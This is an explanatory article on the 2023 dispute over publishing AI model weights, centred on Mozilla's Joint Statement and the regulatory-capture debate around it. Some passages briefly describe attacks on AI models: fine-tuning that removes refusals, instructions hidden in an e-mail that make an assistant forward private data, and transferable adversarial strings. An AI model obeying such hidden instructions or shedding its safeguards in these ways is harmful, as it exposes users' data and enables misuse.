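# Mozilla's Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness and the AI Alliance

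## The dispute over open and closed AI models in 2023

In 2023 the companies and researchers who build large AI models split over whether developers should publish them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept their strongest models on their own servers and sold access. Meta released models for others to download, as did smaller developers such as Stability AI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Governments were drafting their first rules for the most capable systems, which turned a dispute about scientific custom and business models into one about law. Two groups organised in support of open release. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness on 31 October, and IBM and Meta launched a coalition called the AI Alliance on 5 December.

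### What a developer publishes

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data, mostly text from the web, and that others adapt for many uses. It consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program turns a passage of text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

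Training sets a model's weights. Let θ stand for all the weights and L(θ) for the model's average error when it predicts the training text. Each step of training replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the step moves θ a small distance, set by η, in the opposite direction. Meta spent about 1.7 million hours of graphics-processor time on such steps for the largest version of Llama 2, its main model of 2023. The result was a set of files containing 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

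Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure, but starts from the finished θ and uses a much smaller set of chosen examples. It costs little because the model already has a general command of language. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford took the smallest of Meta's earlier LLaMA models, with 7 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on 52,000 sample instructions and answers for less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions as a chatbot does. Alpaca is a derivative model, meaning one made by further training or altering a released model. Work of this kind worried a Google employee, who claimed in a memo leaked that spring and quoted by DailyAI that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion weights what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The comparison was one employee's polemic, not a measurement, but adapting a model did cost much less than training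 one.

Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests. These refusals are stored in the model's weights, and further fine-tuning can weaken them. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) describes how a third party could fine-tune an openly released model on a dataset built for phishing or hacking. Anthropic concluded that anyone who publishes a model capable of serious misuse would have to harden it beforehand in a way that survives fine-tuning by others.

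A company that keeps its model's weights private can still restrict the model after release. Anthropic's examples include adding filters that detect and block a newly discovered misuse, and allowing fine-tuning only for customers who have verified their identity. The company can also close an account or retire the model. These measures do not work on weights that people have already downloaded. Those people can copy the model, alter it and run it offline without the developer's knowledge. A licence can forbid misuse, but enforcing it requires finding the offender. Just Security wrote that once weights are released, the model exists permanently and nobody can withdraw it.

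Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has released them. This alarmed critics of open release, but it was a large part of what supporters valued. A hospital or start-up that runs its own copy does not depend on the developer's prices, and nobody can change the model or cut off its access.

### Degrees of openness

In 2023, AI developers chose among several ways of providing access to their models, although people spoke of models as either "open" or "closed."

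OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and offered it only as a service. People used it through ChatGPT or a paid programming interface, while the model ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI withheld the model's size, design and the make-up of its training data from its technical report.

Llama 2 was an open-weight model, meaning that people could download its weights even though Meta withheld the training data. Meta also published the code to run it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that people can adapt open-weight models and use them in their own products, and do not have to buy access through the developer. Llama 2's licence permitted commercial use, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for separate permission, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a rival language model.

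Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released in April 2023, came close to full open source. EleutherAI published the weights, the training code and the training data, along with 154 snapshots of each model taken during its training. Outsiders could therefore study how a model developed its behavior, and could in principle retrain it from scratch. The largest Pythia model had 12 billion weights and was far weaker than GPT-4.

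Meta called Llama 2 open source, a claim that was disputed within weeks. Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, cites researchers who judged the claim "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". No organization had yet settled what open-source AI had to include. Most people on both sides of the policy argument called both Llama 2 and Pythia "open source", and in quotations from that year the phrase often means only open weights.

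### The year in order

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a full copy, and the weights spread beyond Meta's control. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in June to ask how the company had assessed the risks.

On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, this time to the public and for commercial use. Eight days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work on frontier models, which are foundation models at or near the highest capability of their time. Meta did not join until the following year.

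On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it instructed the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing model weights.

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where 28 countries signed a declaration. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reports that most of the large American developers, including Meta, also signed a non-binding agreement to let governments test their models before release. The open release of models came up repeatedly in the closed sessions. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said the roundtables she attended reached no real consensus on it.

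Negotiations on the European Union's AI Act stalled over foundation models after France and Germany objected in November to the rules under discussion. On 5 December, the day before the final talks, Lazzaro noted that the act might be shelved if they failed, because European elections were due the next year. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 8 December.

### LeCun's accusation

The sharpest exchange of the year took place on the social network X, in the days around the Biden order. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, had testified to the Senate intelligence committee in September (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He was one of three researchers the press called the "godfathers" of AI. The other two, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had spent the year warning that AI might threaten human survival.

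On 29 October the physicist Max Tegmark, a campaigner on AI risk, thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for taking such warnings seriously. He added that nobody could refute them "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying", and accused them of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* also quotes the latter phrase. LeCun said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research.

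Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. LeCun had in mind requirements such as licences and audits, which cost roughly the same for large and small developers, so a rich company can afford them and a small one may not be able to. Developers of open models face a further difficulty because they cannot vouch for how others use a model after its release. LeCun argued that if such rules drove out open models, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI platforms and, through them, what people read and see.

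He had made the charge before. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he attributed the calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" among leading firms that trusted only themselves to build AI safely. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, reported the same complaint from Gurley, a prominent venture capitalist, in September. In October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source.

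Hassabis replied within days. According to DailyAI, he told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He cited risks including misinformation, deepfakes, misuse by malicious people and, in the longer term, the behaviour of systems more capable than humans. He argued that talks on regulating such systems had to begin early. Mint's *DeepMind chief defends AI warning* (2023) also reported the rebuttal. Hassabis defended DeepMind's motives and the reality of the risks, but left open whether rules written for sincere reasons could still have the effect LeCun predicted.

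Altman was less direct. He disagreed "respectfully" with Ng during a talk at Cambridge, Capital Brief reported. On 16 November, at a business summit in San Francisco, he said that current AI did not need heavy regulation. Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, adds that he did not want regulators to go after start-ups or open-source models, or regulatory capture to favour leaders like OpenAI. This was consistent with a passage OpenAI had published in May, when Altman was also asking Congress to license the most capable models. Bryson (2023) quotes the passage in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*. In it, Altman and two colleagues said that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits.

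The exemption counts against part of the accusation, since a company trying to smother every small rival would be unlikely to propose it. But it protects open models only while they stay behind the leading ones, and LeCun wanted the platforms that everyone would come to depend on to be open. Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of technology, had the opposite objection. She read the passage as an attempt to keep most AI products unregulated while OpenAI held on to its market.

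Anthropic conceded in its 2024 policy paper that it was "not an impartial actor" on open models, since it sells closed ones, and that restrictions on open release were themselves prone to capture. It also judged that the vast majority of existing systems, perhaps all of them, were safe to publish. LeCun continued to make the accusation. When a senator took up an Anthropic warning about AI-assisted hacking, LeCun told him he was "being played" (Fortune, 2025). Amodei did not respond at length until July 2026, after Anthropic had declined to sign an industry letter defending open-weight models. In a post published by Anthropic, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on such models, and that a ban would indeed shield American companies from competition but this "has never been my goal". He asked instead for mandatory safety tests on every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

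In October 2023, Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. This is evidence against the idea that big companies invented the fear of extinction. It is much weaker evidence against LeCun's accusation, which was only that Hinton was helping the companies "inadvertently".

LeCun wrote on 1 November that regulating products was fine, and necessary where lives were at stake, as in driving assistance, but he opposed regulating research and development, above all through limits on computation. Platformer compared the dispute to one over a newly invented hammer, whose defenders would let anyone buy one and punish assault, while its critics would license every buyer. Hinton rejected comparisons with ordinary tools and suggested sarcastically that people might as well open-source nuclear weapons to make them safer. A foundation model can write malicious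 code and mark homework from the same weights, whereas a hammer does one carpenter's work at a time and a nuclear weapon has no classroom use. Neither comparison settles whether the law should treat the publication of a powerful model as a danger or as a safeguard, which is what the two coalitions were asking governments to decide.

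## The case for special rules on frontier models

People who thought publishing a powerful model was dangerous wanted the law to regulate developers before they released the weights. Sam Altman gave the best-known version of this idea to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write. Altman proposed safety standards with tests for dangerous capabilities, audits by independent experts, and a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw the licence. Licensing, in this debate, means that a developer needs the government's permission to train or release certain models.

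At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he did not want licences for existing models. He said the easiest way to draw the line was by the amount of computation that goes into a model, but he thought a line based on ability would be more accurate. His examples were the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. He also asked the senators to spare small companies and open-source projects, as OpenAI proposed in writing the same month. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, asked Congress to regulate the uses of AI instead.

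### Why regulate the model itself

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea at length. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They defined "frontier AI" as foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The models on the market in 2023 did not appear to them to have such capabilities, but they wanted duties to begin before anyone knew whether the next ones did.

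Most AI law under discussion was application-level regulation, which governs how people use AI in areas such as policing or power grids. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules valuable but incomplete, because a regulator can inspect a hospital that uses a model but not a criminal gang or hostile government that gets a copy. They therefore argued for frontier-model regulation, which places duties on the developers of the most capable models because of what those models can do. They based their argument on three problems.

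Dangerous capabilities may appear without warning. A model's average error on its training text falls smoothly as developers add computation, data and weights, but particular skills can improve abruptly. Researchers have seen this with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Developers can also miss abilities in a finished model. Users found after release that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and a model can do more when connected to a search engine.

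Critics called the sudden jumps a mirage created by the way researchers score answers. Suppose a task needs a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. It gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. If p climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, so the score jumps even though the underlying skill grew evenly. Anderljung and colleagues thought the problem remained, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and nobody knows beforehand which smooth measure will predict the result that matters. That is a fair answer for a regulator who must decide before a training run, but it means the jumps are surprising because forecasts are poor, and better tests could improve those forecasts. Anderljung and colleagues also asked for more research of that kind.

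Supporters of special rules also argued that safeguards on a released model fail. Users find prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. An attacker can hide instructions in an e-mail, and an AI assistant that reads it may forward the owner's private data. Developers also cannot determine during training which requests are harmful, because the same writing skill serves a company newsletter and a propaganda campaign.

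Finally, capabilities spread beyond the developers who first build them. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 while running one cost very little, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. Outside researchers published a reproduction of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, two years after DeepMind announced it. DeepMind needed about seven months to build a language model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3. Someone might also steal a model's weights before its developer releases it.

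Anderljung and colleagues called the open-sourcing of AI models an important public good. They compared the exception they had in mind to security researchers' custom of keeping a newly found flaw secret until the affected company has a patch. The comparison is imperfect because there is no patch for a model that can help design a pathogen, so its embargo would last until society had other defences.

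### Standards, reporting and compliance

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed regulation with three parts. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards and keep revising them. Registration and reporting rules, along with audits and whistleblower protection, would let regulators see what developers were doing. Measures to ensure compliance with the standards could range from voluntary certification, to an authority that could name and fine offenders, to mandatory licences.

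They suggested licences only for the highest-risk work, and warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified. They compared a licence to release a model to the approval of a new drug. They also considered licensing development, because a model can leak before release, and compared this to the special certificate that American law requires for experimental aircraft. They quoted Jason Matheny, head of the policy research institute RAND, who went further than Altman on open models. He wanted the government to be able to say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

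The safety standards included four grades of release:

- A model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions.
- If the tests left real uncertainty, the developer might limit the transfer of weights to high-risk parties and watch for new dangers over a period such as twelve months.
- If a model had some severely dangerous uses and some safe ones, the developer could release it with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and close monitoring.
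- If nobody could contain the severe risks, the developer should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

The safeguards in the third grade work only while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For a developer of open weights, the third grade is in practice the same as the fourth, so a model with the same assessment result could be released closed but not open.

The paper suggested a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, as one way to decide which models to cover. Its example was 10²⁶ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, which it estimated would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone. A common estimate for training a language model is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. Meta trained the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights, on 2 trillion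 fragments. That gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/120 of the threshold.

The authors saw a loophole, since someone could take an open model below the compute threshold and train it further until the total exceeded the threshold. They suggested minimal requirements on the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude under any threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁶, that means 10²⁵ or 10²⁴, and the lower figure is only a little above Llama 2. The suggestion is in an appendix, among several options that the authors did not firmly recommend, but anyone planning to publish a successor to Llama 2 had reason to notice it.

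They acknowledged that their licensing scheme could concentrate power in the licensed companies, that officials could abuse it, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise could drift towards industry's view. Against regulatory capture they proposed waiting periods before officials take jobs with the firms they regulate, and against concentration they proposed subsidies for small developers' compliance costs. These ordinary remedies would reduce the effect that Yann LeCun predicted but would not rule it out.

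### Models too risky to publish

Anderljung's group treated open release as a side issue, but it was the main subject of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, including Anderljung. They accepted that open-sourcing had done far more good than harm for most software and AI, but argued that for some models likely to appear soon, the risks would outweigh the benefits, "at least initially". They counted any model with open weights as open-source, whatever its licence.

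Most of the argument concerns whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software it usually helps defenders, because attackers would probably find a flaw anyway, programmers can write a patch quickly, and automatic updates distribute the patch. Seger and colleagues, who took this analysis from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, thought AI models differed at each step. Engineers often cannot find the source of a bad behaviour inside a model, their fixes tend to be partial, and nobody can make users install them. Some users have a reason to refuse, because a safety update often blocks something the older version would do.

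Deleting one line of code switches off the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and a related model, Vicuna, to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful instructions when added to a request. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. This is evidence that publishing one model can expose others. It also illustrates a benefit of openness, since researchers working with open weights discovered the weakness in the closed products. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion on offence and defence tentative and expected the balance to vary from model to model.

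The paper recommended that developers assess risk before any open release, including what outsiders could turn the model into by fine-tuning it. It called for standards that treat weights, training code and data separately, because each lets people do different things. It said governments should enforce these measures through liability, fines or licensing where the stakes are high, and that developers who withheld a model should look for other ways to provide the benefits of openness. The paper suggested substitutes for each of the main benefits.

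| Benefit of open release | Substitutes offered by Seger and colleagues | What the substitutes lack |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can test the model | Release in stages, downloads for vetted auditors, special access for researchers, rewards for reporting safety failures | The developer may choose friendly testers and limit what they see |
| More people can improve the model and build on it | Plug-ins, access for identified customers, joint projects with trusted researchers | Outsiders cannot fine-tune freely, and studying a model's inner workings needs nearly full access |
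| Control over AI spreads beyond a few firms | Democratic oversight of development and release decisions | Nobody outside the firm holds a copy that it cannot withdraw |

OpenAI had offered prizes worth $20,000 for safety reports on ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 submissions but said they revealed little that its own testers had missed. The substitutes looked best for testing but were weakest on control, which was LeCun's chief concern.

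### What the executive order required

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 took up the reporting block and left licensing out. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets a president demand information from industry. Companies that were developing a model above 10²⁶ operations, or intended to, had to keep the government informed of the following:

- their training activities, planned and under way, and the physical and digital security around them;
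- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the reports had to include any results on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software flaws, influenced real or virtual events, or could copy itself. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the main threshold was about five times higher. Companies had to report their test results but did not have to pass a test or ask permission.

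The order's only provision on open weights was the Commerce Department's study, which was to be based on a consultation and reach the president within 270 days. The order did not restrict or delay publication of weights, and the department's July 2024 report did not recommend restrictions. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Three answers to the consultation

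The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on open-weight models in February 2024. Even commenters who worried about open weights gave widely different answers. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked the government in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and to get better at predicting when highly capable AI would arrive.

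In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a different reason for caution, national security. He pointed out that American export controls limited China's supply of advanced chips, but that a Chinese laboratory without enough chips to train a strong model could download an American one. He also listed benefits of open weights, including closer study of models and less dependence on a single supplier. He found it potentially attractive to encourage the spread of American models close to or slightly ahead of Chinese ones, so that rivals came to depend on them, while discouraging the spread of the most advanced models.

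The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a mixed group of experts convened at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, took the mildest position in its 2024 comment, *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Open Foundation AI Models*. It rejected wholesale restrictions and proposed "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release, together with a policy bias towards openness. It also doubted that computation alone could show which models deserve scrutiny. Stable Diffusion 2 took much less computation to train than prominent language models, and the group did not want its risks overlooked. It wrote that rule-makers should treat as separate questions what a threshold is meant to capture, how to measure that, where to set the threshold and what happens when a model crosses it. Under that scheme, 10²⁶ operations might be a sensible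 trigger for disclosure but a poor one for a ban.

### Whether a licence could work

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued against licensing in a June 2023 essay, *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks*. They argued that capable models were already public and training costs were falling fast, so a government could keep the technology in a few hands only by policing computer hardware ever more intrusively. They also argued that licences would concentrate the market, leaving many products dependent on a handful of models, where a single flaw could affect all of them. They preferred to strengthen defences where attackers strike.

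Seger and colleagues cite figures that support the point about cost. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million, and by September 2022 an equally powerful model was in theory available for $450,000. That is a tenfold fall in 27 months, or a factor of about 2.8 a year. At that rate, the $100 million model at the edge of the proposed threshold would cost $10 million after a little over two years and $1 million after about four and a half.

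The best reply is that, even if this arithmetic is right, a licence can still delay the spread of new capabilities. The cost of matching an old model was falling, but spending on the newest ones was rising, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion each. For a time, only a few firms could build them, and a regulator could find those firms. On this view, a licence gives defenders some years to work with the new capabilities before everyone has them. This also explains the word "initially" in Seger and colleagues' recommendation. Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They suggested lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and said that if millions of people could one day afford to build such models, regulators should turn towards use and defence.

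The reply therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and whether anyone uses it. Kapoor and Narayanan's defences would be needed either way. Foreign laboratories are a harder problem because an American licence does not bind them. Withers expected that rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap between open and closed models. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading American systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

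### The argument in July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 prompted reports that American officials might bar US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other firms signed a letter against restrictions, which Anthropic declined to sign. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that critics, including Trump adviser David Sacks, saw the scrutiny of open weights as possible regulatory capture.

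In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the worst case might be a model that China trained in secret for its army. He also feared misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, where he thought open models potentially riskier because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. A ban on use by American businesses would not help prevent such attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

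Instead, he wanted the United States to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and to act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He said such distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. He also supported mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models, with an exemption for weaker models such as those of start-ups and universities.

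In 2023 Seger and colleagues expected to conclude that some models were too dangerous to publish. Amodei wanted to use the tests to determine whether open models carry more risk at all. He disputed the industry letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that someone might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well. By his own argument, though, this was a hypothesis that still had to be tested.

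The same tests can affect open and closed developers differently. If a government can block a release because of a bad result, the test works like the release licence that Anderljung and colleagues described. After a bad result, a company that sells access can add safeguards on its own servers, but a developer of open weights would need the lasting kind of hardening that Anthropic had called for in 2024. Amodei pointed to early research on training methods that might provide it. He also wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought it might agree to limited cooperation, because it too has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

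## The Joint Statement and the people who signed it

Mozilla released the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, an open letter, on 31 October 2023, during the debate over rules for frontier AI. It organised the letter with the Institute of Global Politics, a research centre at Columbia University. François, Bdeir and Péran (2024), in *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety*, report over 1,800 signatories and call them "leading experts and community members". Camille François of Columbia and Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, head the list.

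### The day before the summit

The summit at Bletchley Park opened the next morning. In *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a Mozilla blog post from the following week, Surman and a co-author complained that the summit had started from existential risk, the possibility that AI might destroy humanity. They thought the public was hearing about only two attitudes to AI, "unbridled optimism, or existential fear", and not hearing from the researchers and activists who had worked for years on harms such as discrimination. A letter published on the eve of the summit could bring those people to the attention of ministers and reporters before the meeting set the terms of the debate.

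The British government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations* lists both the Mozilla Foundation and Columbia University as attendees, but Mozilla also joined a protest against the event. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that large technology companies dominated his summit, as Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* names Mozilla among the signatories, along with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of those companies. The next day Mozilla published a letter whose signatories included two senior people at Meta.

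The Joint Statement competed for attention with President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported Mozilla's letter alongside academics' worries about the order. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the order could have "huge repercussions" for open-source AI, although it restricted no releases and only commissioned a study of open weights. On the same day as Mozilla's letter, a group including Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell called for joint research and policies to prevent "unacceptable risks from advanced AI", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the three "godfathers" of AI, therefore signed different statements with the same date.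 The two demands are compatible, since a person can want both international limits on dangerous systems and more openness about the rest.

### The argument step by step

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* has fewer than 400 words. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Open models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly.
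2. Proprietary technologies carry the same risks.
3. Public access and scrutiny make technology safer.
4. Tight proprietary control is therefore not the only path to protection from large-scale harm.
5. A rush to the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power.
6. Openness supports independent research, public accountability and the entry of new firms.
7. Governments and others should therefore embrace openness, transparency and broad access.

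The opening concession matters because some defenders of open release talked as if the danger were invented. The signatories named two different dangers, ill-equipped developers and malicious users. Better tools and documentation can help developers who want to build a safe product but fail, while people who intend harm will either ignore the documentation or use it for that purpose.

People also abuse proprietary technology, but this does not show that open and proprietary models are equally risky. A government needs to know the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A week later, Surman and his co-author went further and wrote that internet history shows proprietary technologies to be "just as likely to be abused", but they did not compare rates of abuse. Even if abuse were equally likely, the remedies would differ, because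 a company can close an abuser's account but cannot take back a downloaded file.

Most of the argument rests on the claim about public access and scrutiny. The signatories say they have seen it confirmed "time and time again" but give no example. Surman and his co-author gave one in their blog post: open source had helped to expose critical bugs in software used for AI development. Those bugs were in ordinary code, which programmers can patch. *AI Insight Forum* (Surman, 2023), his written submission to the US Senate, gives a more relevant example, the attack on closed chatbots that researchers developed with the help of open models. Their research exposed a real weakness but also produced a working attack.

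The organisers later found a better authority in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) quotes the agency on a consensus among security specialists that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. The agency's officials drew the comparison with AI themselves, though they added that nobody can anticipate all of AI's uses. A month before the Joint Statement, Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues had accepted this lesson for ordinary software but denied that it carries over to AI models, whose flaws are harder to find and fix. The signatories did not address that objection.

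### Did anyone believe in the "only path"?

In the Joint Statement's sharpest sentence, the signatories called the idea that "tight and proprietary control" is the only path to safety "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It is hard to find a prominent advocate of rules for frontier AI who held that view. Markus Anderljung and his co-authors, like Seger's group, valued open release in general and would have restricted only some future models. Sam Altman asked senators to spare open-source projects. Jason Matheny of RAND went further than Altman but was still talking about a subset of models.

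Surman and his co-author wrote that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose approaches that "would shut down open-source AI", and linked to a news report on Altman's Senate testimony to show whom they meant. That overstates Altman's proposal, under which only the strongest open models would have needed a licence.

A single counterexample, such as Pythia, EleutherAI's small and fully documented family of models, would refute a claim that proprietary control is the only safe way to handle any foundation model. But Seger's group claimed that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish for a time, and no number of harmless open models can refute that. Only the general claim that public access makes technology safer could do so, and only if it holds without exception, even for a model that can help design a pathogen.

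By the following spring, the organisers were describing their opponents more accurately. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) cites Seger's paper as an example of the view that restricting access to open models is "a key lever" against their risks. That wording presents restriction as one of several tools, and people can disagree about when to use it.

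### Power, research and new firms

The warning about regulation is hard to dispute because the signatories worded it so cautiously. They wrote that rushing to the "wrong kind" of regulation "can" concentrate power. Someone who favours licensing could agree and add that licensing is the right kind. The signatories appealed to history without naming an episode. Mozilla later named one in *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024), the American export controls on encryption in early web browsers, which it called counterproductive. Those controls are a good example of a government restricting the spread of software to little purpose, but not of a rule that concentrated a market in a few firms. Surman explained the mechanism better in his Senate submission, where he argued that a restrictive licensing regime would disadvantage small companies, start-ups and open-source developers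 and turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers.

Each of the three purposes that the signatories gave for openness needs something different:

- Independent research on a model's inner workings needs the weights, and research on how training shapes a model also needs the data and the intermediate versions.
- For accountability, the signatories wanted to help regulators "adopt tools to monitor large scale AI systems". A regulator can use an open testing tool on a closed model if the law obliges the company to grant access, so this purpose does not require anyone to publish a frontier model's weights.
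- Lower barriers to entry require weights that firms may legally use and change, and the money to run them.

The signatories hoped that lower barriers would help "new players focused on creating responsible AI". But free weights lower the barrier for everyone, including the ill-equipped developers the signatories mention a few lines earlier in the statement. Free weights also lower it less than the word "open" suggests. Basdevant and colleagues, several of whom had signed the Joint Statement, noted that adapting large models takes expensive hardware, so openness does not necessarily end the dominance of well-funded laboratories.

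### What the text leaves out

The Joint Statement names no bill and sets no compute threshold. It takes no position on the executive order signed the day before or on the European AI Act, which was then in its last weeks of negotiation. It does not define "open" either, but refers to a "dynamic discourse" about the word's meaning and asks for investment in a range of approaches "from open source to open science".

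This vagueness made a broad alliance possible. Stefano Maffulli, head of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, signed the same text as two Meta employees. Three months earlier, his organisation had published its view that the licence of Meta's Llama 2 was not open source. If the text had included a definition, either Maffulli or the Meta employees would probably have been unable to sign.

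The signatories wrote that they held "sometimes divergent" views on how to manage and release open-source AI, but all agreed that "open, responsible and transparent approaches" will be critical to safety. Mozilla later said that some wanted developers to release models in stages, some cared more about other parts of the technology than about the models, and some wanted every component to be as open as possible. Staged release was also on Seger's list of alternatives to open-sourcing. A person could sign the Joint Statement and still support limits on publishing the strongest models, so the signatures are evidence of support for openness in general but not of opposition to any particular rule.

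### Who signed

The page displays 82 names, about 4.5% of the 1,821 signatures it reports. The names are not in alphabetical order and the prominent people come early, so the organisers probably chose them. Their affiliations therefore show the coalition Mozilla wanted to present, and may not resemble those of the other 1,739 signatories. The 82 names divide as follows by the affiliation printed beside each.

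| Affiliation shown | Names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
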